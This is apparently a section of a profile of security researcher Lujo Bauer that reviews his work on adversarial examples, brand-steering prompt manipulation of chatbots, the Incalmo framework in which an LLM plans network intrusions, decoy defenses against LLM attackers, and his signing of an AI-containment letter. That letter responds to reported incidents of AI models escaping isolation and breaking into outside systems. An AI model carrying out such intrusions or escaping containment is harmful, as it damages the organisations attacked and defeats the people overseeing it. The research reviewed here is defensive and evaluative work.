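Most research on adversarial examples does not consider physical attacks and uses the distance between images to estimate whether people would notice a change. An altered image counts as an adversarial example if the network classified the original correctly, misclassifies the altered version, and the distance between the two is below some limit ε. The three common distances are L0, the number of changed pixels; L2, the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values; and L∞, the largest change to any single value.

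Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Earlier work had shown that it isn't necessary. Slightly shifting or rotating a small photo changes nearly every pixel value but leaves the photo looking almost the same. In one example, at least 3,010 of 3,072 values differed.

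To show that a small distance isn't sufficient either, the team needed images that were close to the originals by these measures but looked different to people. They asked 399 people to label pictures of handwritten digits or of objects such as cats and trucks. Some participants saw the originals, some saw images altered to fool only a network, and others saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people too. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

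| Distance | Pictures | Original | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | Objects | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ | Objects | 91% | 79% | 36% |

A member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels, and participants then misread nearly all of them. Such edits can undermine adversarial training, a defense that adds altered inputs to the training data with their original labels. If the distance limit allows a 3 to be altered so much that people read it as an 8, the defense trains the network to label an 8 as a 3.

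The evidence is weaker for the other two distances. The team chose the L2 limit itself because it found no published value for what people can't perceive. For L∞, even the images meant to fool only a network lowered people's accuracy from 91% to 79%, so that limit was arguably too loose. Stricter limits might rule out the misleading images, though Sharif and colleagues note that such limits might also rule out successful attacks. The images were also small, at most 32 pixels on a side. The results show that the distance limit does not guarantee that adversarial examples look right to people, not that published examples look wrong. The team recommended checking with human participants. Distance-based attacks remain a standard research subject, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) cites the 2018 paper.

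### Programs that still run

An attacker who alters malware must keep it doing the same thing, but it doesn't have to look like the original. This requirement is strict because changing arbitrary bytes can break a program, as *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) explains. The threat is less hypothetical than with glasses, since malware authors already try to avoid detection.

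In papers published from 2021 to 2024, Keane Lucas, Sharif, Bauer and others showed that altered programs could keep their function and still evade machine-learning malware detectors. They also found that adversarial training, which adds altered programs to the training data, made the detectors harder to evade. Altered malware can still be correctly labeled as malicious because it does the same thing as before. The defense is less certain against kinds of alteration missing from the training data.

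### Prompts that favor a brand

Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, including Bauer, applied the same idea to chatbots in *LLM Whisperer* (2024). Many chatbots and websites suggest prompts, which users have little reason to distrust. The team asked whether whoever supplies these prompts could steer the answers by changing a few words, without any control over the model.

They began with 449 prompts asking for recommendations in 77 product categories and 75 prompts about social and political topics, such as the most influential US president. They ran these on six open models and collected 1,000 answers to each prompt from each model. Even honest paraphrases sometimes changed the answers greatly. Google's Gemma never mentioned Instant Pot near the start of its answers to one request for a pressure cooker, but always did in response to another.

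Paraphrases can differ in meaning, so the main attack only replaced words with synonyms. For each prompt and brand, the software generated many variants and chose the one most likely to make the model begin its answer with the brand's name or a related word, such as "MacBook" for Apple. In one prompt about game consoles, the changes included replacing "ultimate" with "superior" and "diverse" with "dissimilar". These changes raised the share of long answers that mentioned Xbox by 55.9 percentage points.

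Such large effects were rare. The biggest increase was 78.3 points, but for brands that appeared in up to half of the answers to the original prompt, the average increase was 0.4 to 2.1 points, depending on the model. For social and political topics, it was 0.3 to 1.7 points.

A study with 845 people tested whether users would notice the changes or be influenced by them. Each participant imagined shopping for a product, read one suggested prompt and one answer, and rated both. The researchers used six pairs of prompts that had especially large effects and involved products people cared about.

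| Product | Chose the brand: original prompt | Chose the brand: altered prompt | Noticed the brand: original prompt | Noticed the brand: altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 25.0% | 57.1% | 33.8% | 80.0% |
| Internet provider | 23.9% | 39.1% | 46.2% | 78.2% |
| Parcel delivery | 10.6% | 41.4% | 22.7% | 58.6% |
| Game console | 0% | 11.2% | 18.3% | 64.8% |
| Investment platform | 14.1% | 40.3% | 38.0% | 58.4% |
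| Laptop | 5.3% | 7.1% | 61.3% | 74.3% |

Nine of the twelve differences were statistically significant. Chance could explain both laptop differences and the difference in how many people chose the internet provider. Participants rated the altered and original versions equivalently in 42 of 48 comparisons covering clarity, satisfaction and whether anything stood out. One clear exception was the altered console prompt, which participants found harder to understand. In three other comparisons, they preferred the altered version.

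These figures are for an attacker who tries many prompts and uses only the best, as a real attacker would, but they are a poor guide to the risk from a typical altered prompt. Lin and colleagues argue that even the average effect could be profitable. They estimate that finding a prompt costs at most about 1.2 cents. Showing someone an advertisement costs between 0.4 and 1 cent, so three extra mentions of a brand would cover the cost. This assumes that a mention in an answer is worth as much as an advertisement, which the study did not test.

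The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and newer ones have since replaced them. The method also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which the makers of closed models such as GPT and Claude did not provide. An attacker could instead test many prompts and count the answers. The participants spent no money of their own, so the study measured which brand they said they would pick after one answer, not what they would buy after comparing prices or reading reviews.

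## AI agents in network attack and defense, and Bauer's public positions

Bauer's research on suggested prompts treated the language model as a target, but his newest work uses one as the attacker. Companies test their defenses with red teams, people or software that attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Human red teams are expensive, so Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tried to have an LLM do the job in *Incalmo*. Their coauthors include Bauer and Sekar, and Lucas is now at Anthropic. They first posted the paper in January 2025 and revised it in November.

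### How Incalmo works

An attack on a company usually passes through several machines, and information found on one may only become useful much later, on another. In 2017, for example, intruders broke into the credit bureau Equifax through web servers with a publicly known flaw, found database passwords in plain text on one of them, and copied data from 48 databases.

LLMs that worked directly at a command line did badly at attacking networks. Singer and colleagues tested several such systems on ten emulated networks made of virtual machines running real software. Even in the best system, between 47% and 90% of the LLM's tasks were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network, and the LLM made mistakes in many of the relevant ones. Every result was added to the text that the LLM had to work from, and one command added more than 30,000 characters, mostly file paths.

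Incalmo leaves the LLM with the planning and gives the rest to other software:

1. The LLM chooses a broad task, such as scanning a network, looking for information on a machine, moving to another machine or copying data out.
2. Specialized programs, written in advance by the researchers, turn the task into commands and run them.
3. A database records what the task revealed, and another program works out which routes through the network are now open.
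4. The LLM asks for the facts it needs and chooses the next task.

In a network modeled on Equifax, the LLM first took over a web server that gave it no further access. It then tried another, found login details there, and used them to reach the databases.

### Forty networks without defenders

For the main test, the team built MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The researchers designed ten by hand, basing some on real breaches, and generated the other 30 with an algorithm. In each network, the attacker had to copy important data or take full control of important machines. The comparison system was an LLM working from a command line, using a prompt the team wrote with an expert from an LLM company. Both systems used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts of up to 75 minutes per network.

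| Result | Incalmo | LLM at a command line |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a critical asset in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| Reached a critical asset in all five attempts | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Reached at least half the assets, all attempts combined | 21 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Reached every asset, all attempts combined | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The paper's headline figures, 37 and 3, come from its most lenient measure, which requires reaching only one asset in one of five attempts. According to the team's summary, successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in LLM fees, but one of its charts shows that reaching every asset took up to 70 minutes.

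Part of Incalmo's advantage came from preparation. It had ready-made attacks for known flaws, and Anthropic acknowledges in its account of the project that the researchers built some of the tools with the test scenarios in mind. With the broad tasks, each of ten LLMs, including small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded on at least six of ten networks. When the team replaced the broad tasks with 19 ready-made low-level actions, none of the LLMs succeeded on any network. When an LLM took over all the work of the specialized programs in three networks, it failed in all three. In Incalmo, the LLM chose the course of the attack on its own but depended on software written by people to carry it out.

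Nobody defended these networks, and all the flaws in them were publicly known. Singer told Cybersecurity Dive that it was unclear how well Incalmo would work on other networks or how well modern defenses would hold up against it. Press reports from July 2025, including Cybersecurity Dive's, describe an earlier version of the study, in which LLMs fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four. The 30 generated networks in the revised paper partly reduce the uncertainty about other networks, but it is still unclear how well modern defenses would hold up.

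The models are also old, and newer ones appear to need less help. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 26 of 40 vulnerable web applications without a description of the flaws. These were single applications, not whole networks, but the result suggests that the figure of 3 in 40 for an LLM without Incalmo is out of date.

### Should the code be public?

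Singer and colleagues released Incalmo and MHBench as open source. They acknowledge that attackers could also use Incalmo, but say that earlier dual-use tools, such as programs that search for bugs, have often helped defenders more than attackers. They also argue that real attackers already use LLMs, that cheap automated red teams would let defenders test their networks more often, and that policymakers need ways to measure what LLMs can do. They informed leading LLM companies of their results so that the companies could add safeguards.

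The objection is that an intruder can use the same code. A network's owner who runs Incalmo gains protection only after fixing what it finds, while an intruder can exploit the same finding at once. ARTEX, a different open-source attack system, gives this objection some support. It came out in July 2026, and by late August both spies and attackers seeking money were using it, according to Roh and colleagues.

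In 2025, the limits of the available models offered some protection against AI-run attacks. A safeguard kept Singer's team from testing OpenAI's GPT-5, and the DeepSeek and Llama models they tried could not run commands correctly. Working attacks therefore depended on models from a few companies that could watch for misuse. That protection has since weakened. When Roh and colleagues ran ARTEX on a newer DeepSeek model, ARTEX broke into 20 of 40 applications.

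The argument from history is less convincing than it was in 2025, because the new tools take much less skill to operate than many older ones did. The case for releasing MHBench is stronger, because other researchers can use it to compare attacks and defenses without using a real network.

### Perry: decoys against attackers

In a related project, Bauer's group studied cyber deception, which means placing decoys in a network to mislead, slow and expose an attacker. A decoy can be a file, a set of login details or a whole machine (a honeypot). Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so any contact with one is suspicious.

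*Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for testing such defenses on emulated networks. The user describes an attacker and a defender in general terms, for example "if a machine touches a decoy, restore it to a clean state". Perry translates these descriptions into commands, so the same strategy can run on different networks. The team used it to run 55 combinations of attacker, defense and network, mostly with attackers that followed a fixed script.

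The value of decoys varied greatly. In the Equifax-like network, one arrangement caused a 49% delay for an attacker that copied the original intruders, but only a 2.5% delay for an attacker that already knew the network. Static decoys usually slowed attackers without stopping them. Defenses did much better when they reacted to contact with a decoy and could detect that contact reliably. With closer monitoring of each machine, one scripted attacker reached 3% of its goals in the Equifax-like network, down from 86%, but still reached 60% in a network modeled on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, down from 100%.

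The team also tested an attacker controlled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with ten trials for each defense:

| Defense | Trials in which the LLM took data | Share of commands spent on decoys |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 2 of 10 | 0% |
| Static decoys | 0 of 10 | 92% |
| Layered decoys | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| Decoys with a reaction to contact | 0 of 10 | 88% |

Getting two successes in ten trials without decoys and none in ten trials with a given defense is weak evidence that decoys prevent theft. If the defense had no effect, the second success would fall in the same group as the first 47% of the time by chance (9 of the 19 remaining trials). This is the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, and researchers usually want a value below 5%. Pooling all 30 trials with decoys lowers it to about 6%, but that treats three different defenses as one.

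The commands are better evidence because they show that this LLM spent most of its effort on decoys. But it failed in eight of ten trials even without decoys, so the test reveals little about a more capable attacker. Singer and colleagues call the finding an early result.

Newer studies of decoys report mixed results. Roh and colleagues combined decoys with a router that sent confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of the application. This cut successful attacks on the real application from 26 of 40 to 5 for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 20 of 40 to none for ARTEX. In *Rouxii* (2026), Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis found that LLM attackers correctly identified 97% of honeypots when their instructions explained the telltale signs, compared with 19% otherwise. The results are compatible because Cordeiro and colleagues used widely available honeypots with known signs, while Roh and colleagues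 designed new decoys for each application. *Optional Traps* (November 2026) notes that few experiments compare a system with decoys to an equally hardened one without them, which makes it hard to tell whether the deception itself prevented an attack.

### What Bauer has written, said and signed

Bauer's fullest public statement on AI is *Using AI to Defend Against Cyber Threats*, an undated policy paper that he and Sekar wrote for Carnegie Mellon University. They argue that defenses for critical infrastructure, such as energy and water systems, are still designed for human attackers. These defenses rely on manually written rules and human-speed responses, which Bauer and Sekar consider too slow against automated attacks.

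They want the United States to adopt a national research strategy for autonomous cyber defense and to invest in studying how well frontier AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also ask for realistic test networks and benchmarks, and for partnerships among universities, companies and government to put the results into practice. Realistic test networks are expensive. In the Perry paper, Singer and colleagues estimated that repeating one set of their experiments on an emulated company with 10,000 machines would cost about $50,600 in cloud computing.

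Bauer and Sekar also write in the policy paper that well-deployed deception can slow and help defeat "most of these AI-driven attackers", which goes beyond their group's evidence. Perry's results for LLM attackers come from one model that rarely succeeded even without decoys, and its broader results come from scripted attackers. Better benchmarks are needed whether or not the claim is true, and the weak evidence is a reason to build them. Bauer and Sekar would also be natural candidates for the funding they recommend.

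Bauer's most recent quoted statement is about CyLab's Cyber Autonomy Initiative, which he and Sekar co-direct. When Amazon became a founding sponsor in September 2026, he told CyLab's news service that the Initiative seeks AI-enabled defenses that are "not just fast and effective, but also trustworthy". He didn't define "trustworthy" in the quotation. According to CyLab (2026), the Initiative studies autonomous attack and defense, cooperation between people and AI, and the computer systems that both require. It also plans a Cyber Autonomy Arena, where researchers can test complete attack and defense systems against each other.

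CyLab intends the Arena to be vendor-neutral and expects the Initiative's technology to be open source. Amazon, which sells cloud and security services, will contribute to the research direction and technical advisory work. Open code and published test conditions would help outsiders check whether the comparisons are fair.

A startup also called Incalmo builds autonomous cybersecurity systems and has raised $8.7 million in seed funding, according to the funding directory Signalbase. Another directory entry, VCBacked's *Incalmo* (2026), places the company in Menlo Park, California, and dates the funding to June 2026. Neither entry names the founders or mentions Carnegie Mellon or Bauer. The shared name and field suggest a link to the research project, but they don't establish one or show that Bauer is involved in the company.

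In October 2026, Bauer signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*, along with 419 others, including Cranor, Christin and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter responds to incidents in which AI models escaped poorly isolated environments and broke into outside organizations' systems. The signatories regard these incidents as failures of both alignment (making models behave as intended) and ordinary security practice. They call for more AI safety research and stronger containment (technical limits on what a model can access and do).

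The letter recommends that organizations developing, deploying or testing cyber-capable models adopt strong containment immediately and, at first, airgap these models (disconnect them from the internet) by default. It also recommends that governments and experts set up an international body to develop standards for models that need more access. Organizations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a record of them, and the reports would eventually become public.

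Signing a statement is weaker evidence of a person's own priorities than writing a paper, because signatories accept a shared text. None of these statements addresses whether AI could cause human extinction, when AI might match general human abilities, or whether developers should pause, so they don't show what Bauer thinks about those questions.

### Can autonomous attackers and defenders be contained?

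Bauer and the other signatories of the containment letter ask researchers to keep cyber-capable models strongly isolated while building or studying them, not to stop that work. His research on autonomous attackers seems compatible with this request, since Incalmo attacked emulated networks, not real companies. Researchers also need to measure what a model can do before they can judge how much isolation it requires, and the planned Arena could provide a controlled place to do so. The letter appeared almost a year after the revised Incalmo paper, so the experiments didn't break a standard that Bauer had already endorsed.

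The experiments would still not have met the letter's default, because Singer and colleagues used commercial LLMs over the internet, and a university cannot airgap a model that runs on a company's servers. The university would need to run a model on its own isolated machines or test at the developer's site. Incalmo also executed Python code that the LLM wrote, with Python's standard library available, so the short list of tasks did not by itself contain the model. Releasing the code is even harder to reconcile with containment, because the researchers cannot control which networks other people attack with it.

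Autonomous defenders pose a different problem because they have to act on working networks, many of which are connected to the internet. A defender that can shut down an infected machine can also shut down a healthy one by mistake. The letter does not rule out such systems, since airgapping is only the initial default and the proposed standards would cover models with more access. Its signatories want a connected model's permitted actions to depend on how well people can predict its behavior. Under that principle, a defender might begin by recommending actions to a person, then be allowed to isolate single machines once tests in a place like the Arena had shown how often it makes mistakes.
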